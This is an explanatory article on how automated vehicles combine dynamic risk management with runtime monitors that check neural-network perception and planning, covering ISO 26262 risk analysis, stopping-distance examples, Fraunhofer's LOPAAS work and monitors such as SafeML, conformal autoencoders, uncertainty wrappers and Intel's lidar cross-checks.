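# Dynamic risk management combined with real-time monitoring of neural networks in autonomous driving

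## What dynamic risk management and runtime monitoring are

Dynamic risk management is a safety approach in which an automated vehicle estimates, while driving, how dangerous its situation is and what it can safely do, and adapts its behaviour to keep the risk acceptable. In conventional automotive safety engineering, engineers instead analyse the hazards during design and fix speeds, distances and reactions to suit the worst conditions they foresee. Dynamic risk management depends on neural networks, programs that learn from examples how to recognise a pedestrian, a lane marking or a wet road. Because a network can be wrong without any outward sign, researchers combine dynamic risk management with runtime monitors, which run alongside the networks and check during driving whether their output is reliable.

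### The driving software

The software of an automated vehicle traditionally consists of three modules that run in sequence. Perception combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a model of which objects are around the vehicle, how fast they move and where the road is free. Planning uses that model to choose a trajectory, meaning a path and the speed along it. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers can debug, improve and replace each module separately, an advantage that *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) stresses. According to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), the modular design still predominates, with a growing share of AI inside the modules.

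Autonomous vehicles use neural networks mainly for perception and increasingly for planning. Nobody can write a rule that identifies a person in every camera image, so engineers train a network on large numbers of labelled images. A learned component is any part of the driving software that engineers train in this way. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* that such a network has no complete specification, and that no available method can show it will work as intended in every situation.

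Some developers go further and train the whole chain together, which they call end-to-end driving. In the purest form, a single network turns camera images directly into steering commands. But the term also covers many systems that keep recognisable perception and planning parts and train them jointly for the final driving behaviour, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains.

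*Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how Waymo, the American robotaxi company, uses a learned model to propose trajectories and a separate onboard validation layer to verify them. Waymo (2026) calls the validation layer non-negotiable. Srikanth Thirumalai, its head of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). The company has a commercial interest in this argument, since some of its rivals rely on single end-to-end systems, but it also has experience from more than 200 million driverless miles.

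Every automated vehicle has an operational design domain, the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which it is designed to drive itself. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, for example, works only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. A vehicle that cannot continue safely has to reach a minimal risk condition, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash".

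### Hazard, risk and the design-time analysis

A hazard, at the level of the whole vehicle, is a behaviour that could lead to harm, such as braking too late or accelerating without cause. Risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method behind BMW's system and treat risk as expected harm, which they measure in injuries per hour of driving. For a hazard that arises in a short-lived scenario, such as a slower car cutting in, they multiply four factors:

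injury rate = rate of the scenario × probability of the hazardous behaviour × probability of a collision × probability of an injury

As a hypothetical example, suppose a certain kind of cut-in happens once every 100 hours, the system reacts too late in one of every 10,000 such cut-ins, half of the late reactions end in a collision, and one in ten of those collisions injures someone. Multiplying these gives 5 × 10⁻⁸ injuries per hour, or one injury every 20 million hours.

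ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, prescribes a coarser version of the same reasoning, called hazard analysis and risk assessment. Engineers list the hazardous events that a malfunction could cause and rate each one on three scales. Exposure is how often the vehicle is in the situation, severity is how badly people would be hurt, and controllability is how well the driver or others involved could still avert the harm. A lookup table in the standard converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). For the mildest events, ordinary quality management is enough. The level sets how much safety integrity a component needs, meaning how confident engineers must be that it will perform its safety function correctly. This work is meant to reduce the remaining factor in the formula, the probability that the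 system misbehaves.

Assigning the ratings takes judgment, though using the table is mechanical. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 such analyses from industrial projects and had two functional-safety engineers review each one independently. The two agreed on about 90 percent of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

Because the analysis happens once, before anyone drives the vehicle, each rating has to hold for every situation in its class. For example, *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) analyzes an automated vehicle that moves around a depot, using two speed classes. The upper class covers 10 to 25 mph, so a vehicle at 11 mph is in the same class as one at 25 mph. The description of possible harm for this class, a life-threatening impact, is based on the top of that range.

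Controllability poses a different problem because the scale assumes that someone is there to take control. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with a lane-keeping assistant. Even a driver with both hands on the wheel could not counter a violent steering movement, so engineers cap the steering force, which requires no complex perception. They can rely on the driver to correct a gentle drift, but not once the driver is allowed to look away from the road. Safety then depends on every component that detects dangerous situations and reacts to them, especially perception. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes keeping the controllability rating and supporting it with fault-injection tests and observer studies.

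The law partly determines how much risk is acceptable. The European regulation calls a risk unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The first global UN rules for automated driving, which a UN forum approved in June 2026, require manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

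### What the worst case costs

A calculation with stopping distances shows what a manufacturer gives up by planning for the worst. Take a car whose sensors cover the road 20 m ahead and which starts to brake 0.5 seconds after an obstacle comes into range. At speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and braking deceleration *a*, the car needs the distance

*d* = *v*·*t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

to stop. On a dry road it can brake at 8 m/s². Setting *d* to 20 m and solving for *v* gives 14.3 m/s, or about 52 km/h. On a wet road, with braking at 4 m/s², the same equation gives 10.8 m/s, or about 39 km/h. If the engineers must choose one speed limit during design and the car will sometimes meet wet roads, they have to choose 39 km/h, and the car then drives at 39 km/h on dry days too. A vehicle with reliable evidence that the road is dry could drive at 52, a third faster, and still stop in time.

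Another option is to exclude wet roads from the operational design domain. Werling and colleagues do something similar in their worked example of a traffic-jam system, which must not operate in rain. Excluding wet roads restores the speed but leaves the passenger without automated driving whenever it rains.

The faster car depends on its networks in a way that the slower car does not. One network may have classified a wet road as dry. Another may recognise a pedestrian late, for example at 15 m when the sensors could have detected them at 20 m. The same equation gives the outcome of each error.

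| Speed | Road | Pedestrian recognised at | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 km/h | wet | 20 m | stops just in time |
| 39 km/h | dry | 20 m | stops with about 7 m to spare |
| 39 km/h | dry | 15 m | stops with about 2 m to spare |
| 39 km/h | wet | 15 m | hits the pedestrian at about 23 km/h |
| 52 km/h | dry | 20 m | stops just in time |
| 52 km/h | dry | 15 m | hits the pedestrian at about 32 km/h |
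| 52 km/h | wet | 20 m | hits the pedestrian at about 36 km/h |

On a dry road, the cautious speed of 39 km/h leaves a reserve of about 7 m, which covers perception errors even though engineers did not include it for that purpose. A car driving at 52 km/h no longer has this reserve. The fixed rule does not give complete protection either, because it allows for the worst road surface but not for the worst network error. On a wet road, a late detection leads to a collision even at 39 km/h.

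Late and missed detections are to be expected. Werling and colleagues state that no current perception system can meet with certainty a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 m with a position error of at most 1 m. More testing will always turn up violations. They consider ISO 26262 poorly suited to this problem because it calls for engineers to resolve every error they find. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards caused by a function's limits rather than by a fault. The European regulation covers the same hazards under "operational safety", with missed detections, fog and low sun among its examples. Under both, the vehicle still needs a way to check, while driving, whether its perception is working well enough for its chosen speed. Runtime monitors are meant to provide this check. Some compare the current image with the training data, and others estimate how likely the network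 is to be wrong.

### The dynamic risk management loop

Schneider and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Germany offer the most complete scheme for combining these pieces. They arrange dynamic risk management as a loop of monitoring, analysis, planning and execution, a pattern common in self-adapting software. All four steps use models that engineers prepared in advance and installed in the vehicle.

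Suppose the car of the example approaches a bus stop. In the monitoring step it gathers the state of its brakes, the estimate of the road surface, the positions of people near the stop, and whatever its runtime monitors report about the networks that produced these estimates. The analysis step has two halves:

- *Dynamic risk assessment* estimates how likely and how severe harm is in the current situation. Here it would weigh the chance that somebody steps into the road. One method from the same institute, SINADRA, does this with a Bayesian network, a graph of variables and conditional probabilities.
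- *Dynamic capability assessment* establishes what the vehicle can safely do now, given its own health and its surroundings. Here it would determine whether the car can really brake at 8 m/s² and whether it is still inside its operational design domain. The institute's method for this half, ConSerts, uses safety certificates with conditions that the vehicle checks while driving.

The third part, *dynamic risk control*, handles planning. It chooses the limits that keep the risk acceptable while reducing performance as little as possible. It might allow 52 km/h on the open road, 39 km/h where the surface estimate is doubtful and less beside the bus stop. Execution applies the limits, and the loop begins again. European law already allows for such responses, since the regulation's definition of a "control strategy" includes a temporary cut in maximum speed because of the road surface.

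Dynamic risk management adapts the design-time analysis described above to the current situation. At design time, engineers can only use the average rate at which people step off the kerb, whereas the vehicle at the bus stop has evidence about the particular people there. Schneider and colleagues expect a vehicle to tolerate some faults and carry on where the present risk is low, and to slow down or change its tactics where the risk is high.

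If a monitor detects high uncertainty in the camera network, this can both lower the sensors' rating in the capability assessment and raise the estimated danger in the risk assessment. Schneider and colleagues warn that the two assessments overlap here and that engineers must divide the work between them carefully. Otherwise, the system could count a single uncertain image twice and slow the car more than it should.

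Researchers outside Fraunhofer also work on capability assessment. *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems* (2024) presents an online monitor that uses quality data from inside the vehicle to determine when the vehicle has reached its performance limits.

### An added layer, not a replacement

Schneider and colleagues place dynamic risk management among several layers and do not want it to carry the final responsibility for safety. The bottom layer, which they call the "last layer of defense", consists of simple mechanisms that engineers build and verify by traditional methods. The more intelligent layers above should work so well that the vehicle hardly ever needs the bottom one, but it has to be there.

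Their reason is safety integrity. The standards grade the measures that developers take against hardware and software faults, and these measures work very well for conventional software. Risk assessment may need learned models, for instance to predict what a pedestrian will do, and they consider it an open research question whether anyone can find equally effective measures for such models. For capability assessment, by contrast, developers can build ConSerts to a high integrity level because they amount to Boolean conditions that safety experts can check by hand.

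The ordinary driving function also has its own safety rules. Schneider and colleagues cite Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for the distances a vehicle must keep from others. Developers fix the formulas' parameters in advance, and human drivers break the resulting rules so often that a vehicle that obeys them can seem overcautious. Dynamic risk management would keep the formulas but adjust their parameters to the situation.

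That last proposal makes the layers' safety responsibilities harder to separate. If the last layer is an emergency brake with its own distance sensor, it will brake as hard as the tyres allow, but a car that has misclassified a wet road as dry will still hit the pedestrian at 36 km/h, because a higher layer permitted too high a speed. Whichever component classifies the road as dry is therefore responsible for safety, whatever the architecture diagram shows. Assigning that classification to the high-integrity capability assessment helps only to the extent that its inputs are correct. Even a flawless Boolean condition will permit 52 km/h if a camera network wrongly classifies the road as dry. The approach therefore depends on the evidence that the networks are reliable.

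### From dynamic safety management to LOPAAS

Dynamic risk management was first called dynamic safety management. *Towards safety-awareness and dynamic safety management* (2018) introduced a framework with monitoring facilities and safety models that a system evaluates during operation. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems* (2019), Weiss and Trapp argued that strict worst-case assumptions would make it impossible to develop autonomous systems at reasonable cost. They wanted systems to consider "the actual case instead of the worst case". Reich and Trapp then introduced SINADRA, a method for estimating risk.

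In October 2021, LOPAAS (Layers of Protection Architecture for Autonomous Systems), a three-year project with a budget of 3 million euros, brought these lines of research together. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *Autonomous systems require a paradigm shift in safety engineering* (2021), IESE contributed dynamic risk management, the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems worked on AI-based situation recognition and on monitoring its uncertainty during operation, and the University of York worked on the safety argument. The partners wanted to address a practical complaint from passengers in carmakers' pilot studies, who had found autonomous vehicles mostly slow and hesitant.

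In Fraunhofer's *On the road with autonomous vehicles* (2023), project leader Rasmus Adler said the approach worked very well in simple environments such as warehouses but still needed work for complex traffic. He added that Hitachi planned to equip its driverless forklifts with it.

Fraunhofer IESE's *Groundbreaking safety standards for autonomous systems* (2024) reports that the project ended in June 2024 with a reference architecture and contributions to several standards, including ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles. The institute called the progress significant but published no speed or collision figures with the announcement. Werling and colleagues write that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, and that existing standards do not explain how to do this for vehicles that let the driver look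 away.

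## How runtime monitors check neural networks

A runtime monitor produces either an alarm or a number for how far the vehicle can trust the network at that moment. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) reviews monitors that leave the network unchanged, so developers can add them without retraining. The review groups these monitors by what they observe: the network's inputs, its internal activations (the intermediate values that its layers compute) or its outputs. A fourth type compares the output with evidence from other sensors.

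| What the monitor observes | What it produces | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as camera images | A measure of how unlike the training data they are | Errors on ordinary-looking inputs |
| Internal activations | A warning that activations lie outside the range recorded in training | Errors that occur with ordinary activations |
| Outputs | An estimate of how likely the output is to be wrong | Errors that the network makes with high confidence, or whose causes nobody listed |
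| Other sensors | A list of objects or measurements that disagree | Objects hidden from all sensors, and errors that the sensors share |

Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor covers all the risks and that developers will have to combine several.

### How researchers measure a monitor

The *true positive rate*, also called recall, is the share of dangerous cases in which the monitor raises an alarm. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases in which it raises one. *Warning time* is the interval between the alarm and the collision or other failure that would follow.

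Suppose a network processes 10,000 images and gets 100 of them dangerously wrong. A monitor that flags 95 of these, and also 99 of the 9,900 harmless images, has a true positive rate of 95 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Its *precision*, the share of its alarms that are justified, is only 49 percent because harmless images are so much more common.

Researchers also differ in what they count as a case. Some count single images, while others count batches of 120 images or whole drives of a few seconds, so two monitors with the same false alarm rate of 1 percent can raise very different numbers of alarms per hour.

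The warning time a vehicle needs depends on its speed and the road conditions. The car from the stopping-distance example, driving at 52 km/h on a dry road, needs 20 m to stop. Without braking, it covers that distance in 1.4 seconds, so the alarm has to come at least 1.4 seconds before the collision would happen. On a wet road, the same car needs 2.3 seconds of warning.

### SafeML: comparing inputs with the training data

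*SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) introduced a monitor that compares recent inputs with the training data. Before the vehicle drives, developers store the distribution of each input feature within each class of training examples. During driving, the monitor buffers recent inputs, groups them by the class the network assigned, and measures how far their distribution is from the stored one. If the distance is small, the vehicle carries on. If it is borderline, the monitor collects more data, and if it is large, the system switches to an alternative or asks a human to take over. The method does not need correct labels for the new inputs, which is essential because none are available during driving.

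SafeML can use several statistical distances. One of them is the Wasserstein distance between two distributions *P* and *Q*:

*W*(*P*, *Q*) = inf ∫ ‖*x* − *y*‖ d*γ*(*x*, *y*)

*P* is like a pile of sand that has to be reshaped into *Q*. Each *γ* is a plan for which grains go where, ‖*x* − *y*‖ is how far a grain travels, and the infimum (inf) selects the plan with the least total movement. For example, if three training pixels have brightness values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and three new pixels have 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, every value moves by 0.3, so the distance is 0.3.

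To judge whether a given distance is large, the monitor calculates a bootstrap p-value. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, draw *B* random resamples, measure how far each one lies from the training data, and count those that lie at least as far away as the new image:

*p* = (number of resamples with *W*(resample, training data) ≥ *W*(new image, training data)) / *B*

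If only 4 of 1,000 resamples are that far away, *p* is 0.004. The monitor computes a p-value for each of the red, green and blue channels and flags the image if any of the three is 0.01 or less. Since each test alone may flag 1 percent of ordinary images, the three together may flag up to 3 percent.

Arshadizadeh and colleagues applied SafeML to a network that classifies German traffic signs, in a larger design that passes the monitor's alarm to a Bayesian network. The monitor compares each image with training images of the class the network predicted, because the true class is unknown on the road. In one case the network misclassified a dark, partly hidden 70 km/h sign as a 60 km/h sign, and the p-values of all three channels were zero. The experiment concentrated on misclassified images and did not give a true positive rate or a false alarm rate for the whole test set. In the ten cases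 the researchers list, SafeML flagged all six misclassified signs, but also two of the four correctly classified ones.

SafeML rests on the assumption that accuracy falls as distance grows. Aslansefat and colleagues tested this on small artificial datasets by converting distances into accuracy estimates. On one dataset, four classifiers were at least 97 percent accurate even in the worst of ten test runs, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance (the largest gap between two cumulative distributions) gave slightly cautious estimates of about 93 percent. The estimates were too optimistic for the fifth, a linear classifier, even though it most needed an alarm. Its accuracy was only 51 percent in its worst run, but the same distance gave an estimate of 77 percent, and a combination of two other distances gave 99 percent.

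Developers also have to decide how many inputs to collect and where to set the threshold. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) chose the number of inputs with a power analysis, which calculates how many samples a statistical test needs to detect a difference of a given size. The analysis gave 91 samples in the driving simulator CARLA, and they raised this to 120 for safety. At 30 frames per second, a buffer of 120 frames takes 4 seconds to fill, and a car at 52 km/h travels 58 m in that time.

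Farhad and colleagues chose the threshold by starting from the distances of misclassified samples and raising the value in small steps. They then compared batches that the classifier had got entirely wrong with batches that it had got 80 percent right. Leaving out batches with accuracy between these levels makes the task easier than it would be on the road. With simulated drivers of moderate style, most of the distance measures separated the two kinds of batch at a suitable threshold. With dangerous drivers, the trade-off between detections and false alarms was much worse.

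SafeML's clearest success was on traffic signs, where it completely separated correct from incorrect classifications. But the network made too few errors to test, so the researchers removed one class of sign from its training to create more. Most of the errors then involved this unknown class. The result is good evidence that SafeML can detect unknown signs, but weaker evidence that it can detect mistakes on known ones. *Q-SafeML* (2025) still describes threshold tuning as a challenge, though it notes that DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites SafeML.

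### Autoencoders, conformal prediction and martingales

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. If developers train it on ordinary driving images, it reconstructs similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error measures how unusual an image is. In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) use this error to trigger an alarm.

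1. Before driving, they compute the reconstruction error of a few thousand calibration images that they kept out of the autoencoder's training.
2. For each new camera image, the autoencoder generates *N* slightly different reconstructions. Each receives a p-value, the share of calibration images whose error is at least as large. This comparison with a calibration set is called conformal prediction.
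3. A formula called a martingale combines the *N* p-values into one score: *M* = ∫₀¹ ∏ *ε* *pₖ*^(*ε*−1) d*ε*, where the product runs over the *N* p-values.
4. A running sum adds the logarithm of *M* at every time step and subtracts a constant, without ever falling below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold.

The martingale is a score that behaves like a gambler's capital in a fair game. For ordinary images, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the score does not grow on average. A run of small p-values makes it grow very fast. Ten p-values of 0.5 give a score of about 0.2, while ten of 0.01 give about 180 million. The running sum then makes a brief oddity less likely to trigger an alarm than a lasting change.

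Conformal prediction lets developers limit the false alarm rate of the single-image test in advance, instead of picking a threshold by trial. If the test raises an alarm for p-values below 0.01, it will flag at most about 1 percent of new images, as long as they come from the same distribution as the calibration images. There is no such guarantee for missed detections, and developers still have to tune the threshold of the running sum.

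Cai and Koutsoukos tested the monitor in CARLA on an emergency braking system whose network estimates the distance to a stopped car from camera images. They trained the network in light rain, then tested it in heavier rain that changed the images but not the tyres' grip. In one run, the distance error rose from a typical half metre to almost 11 m and the car crashed. Over 200 runs, the monitor raised at most two false alarms in the 108 with rain like that used in training and detected the heavier rain in all 92 others. It took 18 to 20 frames on average to react, or just under a second. At the tests' starting speed of 90 to 100 km/h, a car covers roughly 25 m in that time. The researchers chose the thresholds to keep this delay short and do not mention using separate runs to tune them, so the near-perfect results may overstate how well the method works.

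Computation time also limits the method. With 20 reconstructions per image, one check took about 75 milliseconds, but a new image arrived every 50 milliseconds. Ten reconstructions took 37 milliseconds. A variant without an autoencoder needed only about 2 milliseconds and was nearly as accurate. It trains a network to map ordinary images close to a central point and measures how far a new image lands from that point.

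### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

SafeML and the autoencoder both look for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. The danger to passengers, however, comes from wrong outputs. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, point out that an unusual input can be safe and a familiar one dangerous. They recommend judging monitors by how many wrong predictions they detect.

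Cai and Koutsoukos show that a monitor can flag unusual inputs even when the car is driving safely. During a drive in familiar rain, the car passed a speed limit sign that the autoencoder could not reconstruct well. The p-values dropped, although nothing was wrong, and recovered once the sign was out of view. In a second experiment, the researchers ran 105 drives with black lines painted on the road to mislead an end-to-end driving network. The monitor detected the altered road in all 105 drives, but only 69 ended in a crash, so the other 36 alarms were unnecessary as crash predictions. Cai and Koutsoukos leave open whether the images alone contain enough information to distinguish the drives that end in a crash from those that do not. Aslansefat and colleagues acknowledge that some networks cope well with a shift in their inputs, which makes distance a poorer guide to accuracy.

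Networks can also make errors on familiar inputs. In *Safe Perception*, Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues (2022) trained PointPillars, a widely used network that detects objects in lidar data, on one part of a dataset and tested it on another part of the same recordings. At one setting, it missed a cyclist in plain view, even without rain, fog or a painted line.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) separates the two sources of failure in a formula:

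probability of failure ≤ *p*(in) × (1 − *p*(out)) + *p*(out)

Here *p*(in) is how often the network fails on inputs within its intended scope, and *p*(out) is how often it receives inputs from outside that scope. For example, a detector for German stop signs receives out-of-scope inputs when the car crosses into France. Nobody can estimate how often the network fails on such inputs, so the formula assumes that it always does. If the network fails on 1 percent of inputs within its scope and 2 percent of inputs lie outside, the bound is about 3 percent. A perfect out-of-distribution monitor would let the vehicle react to the 2 percent, but the other 1 percent, the failures within scope, would raise no alarm.

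### Monitors of internal activations

Some monitors check the activations of neurons inside the network. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a method by Henzinger and colleagues (2019) that records the range of values each neuron in a hidden layer took during training. Together these ranges form a multidimensional box. If a neuron always stayed between 0 and 3 in training but reaches 5 on the road, the monitor flags the image. Other methods group the activations into clusters and flag an image whose activations lie far from every cluster.

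Activations have an advantage over pixels because they are unaffected by changes in the picture that do not affect the network's processing. They can also reveal errors directly. Yatbaz and colleagues (2024) used activation patterns to detect when a lidar network had missed an object, and found that earlier layers were more informative than the last one. Geissler and colleagues (2023) used activations to detect hardware faults that corrupt a network's calculations without stopping the program.

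A box-based monitor needs access to the network's internals. Schotschneider and colleagues warn that such methods often take a lot of computing power, although a box-based method for object detection by Wu and colleagues (2024) added very little. A simple box also will not detect when two neurons each stay within their usual range but take a combination of values that never occurred in training.

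### Output confidence and uncertainty wrappers

The simplest output monitor uses the network's confidence. A classifier typically gives each class a score between 0 and 1, and if the scores are spread over several classes, the answer is doubtful. A more elaborate method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. Monitors of this kind can miss errors because networks are often overconfident, giving wrong answers high scores, especially on unfamiliar inputs.

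Uncertainty wrappers avoid relying on these scores. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, describe the approach, which comes from Fraunhofer IESE. A wrapper treats the network as a black box and attaches to each output a probability that it is wrong. It allows for three causes of error:

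- *Model fit*: the network has limits even under good conditions, for instance because of too little training data.
- *Input quality*: rain, darkness or a dirty lens degrades the image.
- *Scope compliance*: the vehicle may be using the network outside its intended scope, which the wrapper can check with, for example, the GPS position.

For input quality, the wrapper uses a decision tree that divides driving conditions into groups with similar error rates. One group might contain images taken in heavy rain with a clean lens, and another might contain images taken in heavy rain with a dirty lens. Developers then run the network on a separate calibration set and count the errors in each group. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) explains that the wrapper reports an upper bound on the error probability at a chosen confidence level, rather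 than the raw error rate.

When data are scarce, the upper bound can be considerably higher than the raw error rate. If a group contains 300 calibration images and the network got all of them right, the raw error rate is zero, but the upper bound at 95 percent confidence is 1 percent. Lowering that bound to one error in 10,000 would take about 30,000 images with no errors. A wrapper that divides the data into many groups therefore needs a very large calibration set.

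A car normally photographs the same sign many times as it approaches, and it can combine the network's classifications by majority vote. Combining the uncertainties is less straightforward. Suppose each of ten images has an error probability of 10 percent. Multiplying these probabilities gives one in 10 billion, which is correct only if the errors are independent. If dirt covers half the sign, the network may make the same mistake ten times. Taking the highest of the ten values is safer but loses the benefit of having ten images, while taking the lowest favours whichever estimate is too optimistic.

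Groß and colleagues instead train the decision tree with added features of the image sequence, such as its length, the share of images that agree with the combined answer and the number of different answers so far. They tested this on 1,307 image sequences of German traffic signs, to which they added artificial rain, haze, dirt, motion blur and other defects in combinations based on weather records and street locations. They report that combining images made the classifications more accurate and that the new features improved the uncertainty estimates.

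Because the wrapper uses a decision tree, experts can easily see why it assigned a particular error probability. But that probability is an average over a group of inputs. If the network fails on signs with stickers and nobody included stickers among the quality factors, a sign with a sticker gets the same low error probability as the clean signs in its group.

### Intel's checks against other sensor data

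Researchers at Intel Labs in Germany developed monitors that check the perception system's list of objects against separate evidence. They wanted the monitors to be simple enough to run on safety-certified processors, which are usually less powerful than those that run the main networks.

*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) combines two checks. The sensor check divides the surroundings into a grid and uses lidar to mark which cells are occupied. An occupied cell with no matching object on the list of detected objects suggests a missed object, and a listed object in empty cells suggests a false detection. The plausibility check, which needs no sensor of its own, predicts an object's next position from its previous position and speed, and flags physically unrealistic motion.

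The team took correct object lists from CARLA and inserted errors of known size. They considered position errors of about 1 m dangerous because these can put a pedestrian on the wrong side of the kerb, and speed errors of about 3 m/s dangerous because these can make a moving pedestrian appear to stand still.

| Inserted error | Sensor check | Plausibility check |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting position error | detects from 0.7 m (0.4 m with a finer grid) | does not detect |
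| Brief position error | detects at similar sizes | detects from about 0.4 m when errors are rare |
| Lasting speed error | does not detect | detects only above 6 m/s |
| Brief speed error | does not detect | detects above 2 m/s |

The two checks complement each other in detecting position errors, but both can miss speed errors, such as when the perception system consistently underestimates a pedestrian's speed by 3 m/s. The sensor check is also reliable only for objects that the perception system places too far away, though placing them too close mostly makes the car more cautious. The sensor check produced no false alarms until the position noise reached about 0.3 m, and the plausibility check's false alarm rate stayed below 0.5 percent. At a busy junction, the sensor check detected only about 90 percent of position errors because some objects were hidden from the lidar.

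The 2022 monitor by Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues focuses on missed objects. It checks whether each lidar point belongs to something the car could hit. It always treats a point as an obstacle if the point lies clearly above the road surface and below the height of the car's roof. For ambiguous points, it also uses two neural networks. These can add obstacles but cannot remove any that this height rule identified, even when they make errors.

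The researchers tested this on real recordings published by the ride-hailing company Lyft. They counted the 3,046 objects on the road within 36 m ahead of the car and 8.5 m to the side. The results depend strongly on the confidence threshold below which PointPillars discards a detection.

| System | Missed objects | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, threshold 0.5 | 90 | 9 |
| PointPillars, threshold 0.2 | 20 | 115 |
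| Monitor alone | 4 | 59 |
| PointPillars at 0.5 with monitor | 4 | 62 |
| PointPillars at 0.2 with monitor | 4 | 124 |

The monitor alone found 99.87 percent of the objects with a precision of 98.1 percent. Buerkle and colleagues describe this as a false alarm rate below 2 percent, but that figure is the share of detections that were false (59 of 3,101). The share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm is a different measure, and calculating it would require a count of the harmless cases. The causes of false detections included roadside bushes, low branches and spray behind a car on a wet road.

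At the threshold of 0.5, the monitor recovered 86 of the 90 objects that PointPillars had missed (96 percent), and at 0.2 it recovered 16 of 20 (80 percent). As the network improves, a larger share of the objects it still misses are hard for the monitor to detect too. The four objects that both missed were harmless in this test because each was largely hidden behind a closer vehicle that the monitor had detected. But PointPillars and the monitor's main rule use the same lidar, so both would miss an object that returns no laser light. Buerkle and colleagues therefore recommend additional types of sensor. The test also counted any overlap as a correct detection, so it does not show whether the system would mistake a pedestrian for a post.

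When a vehicle has several sensors and modules, a monitor has to identify which of them are faulty. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes algorithms that represent the modules and the consistency tests between them as a graph, then look for the smallest set of faults that explains the failed tests. If the camera disagrees with both the lidar and the radar, but those two agree with each other, the simplest explanation is a camera fault. In a simulator with Baidu's Apollo driving software, the algorithms typically took under 5 milliseconds and detected failures early enough to stop the car in realistic scenarios. They can identify only a limited number of simultaneous faults, depending on how much redundancy the system has.

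### Monitors for learned planners and end-to-end networks

A planner's output is harder to judge than a perception network's, which is at least in principle either right or wrong, because several trajectories are usually acceptable. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, addressed this problem with SelfOracle, an early monitor for end-to-end driving networks. They argued that little can be learned from a single steering angle and that a monitor should predict whether the car is about to crash or leave the road.

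SelfOracle uses an autoencoder trained on ordinary driving. The developers fit a probability distribution to its reconstruction errors and choose a threshold that keeps the expected false alarm rate below a set level. During driving, the monitor tracks the trend in the error. In 72 simulations with added rain, snow and darkness, it predicted 77 percent of the crashes and departures from the road, up to 6 seconds ahead, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent in ordinary conditions. Six seconds is ample for the 52 km/h car, but typical warnings are shorter. Because SelfOracle checks only the camera images, it cannot detect a steering error on a sunny, familiar road.

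*Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (Cai, Li and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes an autoencoder monitor that uses both the image and the network's prediction. In tests on a network that estimates distances for emergency braking, the monitor detected deliberately manipulated images with a short delay.

In the more recent *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025) equipped an autonomous racing car with a classifier that predicts whether the track ahead is straight or bends gently, moderately or sharply to the left or right. The classifier can assign belief to a set of neighbouring classes, such as "moderate or sharp left", when the image does not allow a finer distinction. If the classifier's uncertainty is high, the controller reduces the speed the planner requested.

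The classifier correctly identified 75.5 percent of 184 ordinary test images, compared with 67.9 percent for a standard network. Its uncertainty was clearly higher on 268 deliberately confusing scenes with fallen or randomly placed cones. Most of its mistakes were between neighbouring classes. Many mistakes came with high uncertainty, which is when a warning is useful, but others came with low uncertainty, and the car would not slow down for those. The classifier also does not examine the planned trajectory, so it cannot detect when the planner chooses a bad path through a bend that both have recognised correctly.

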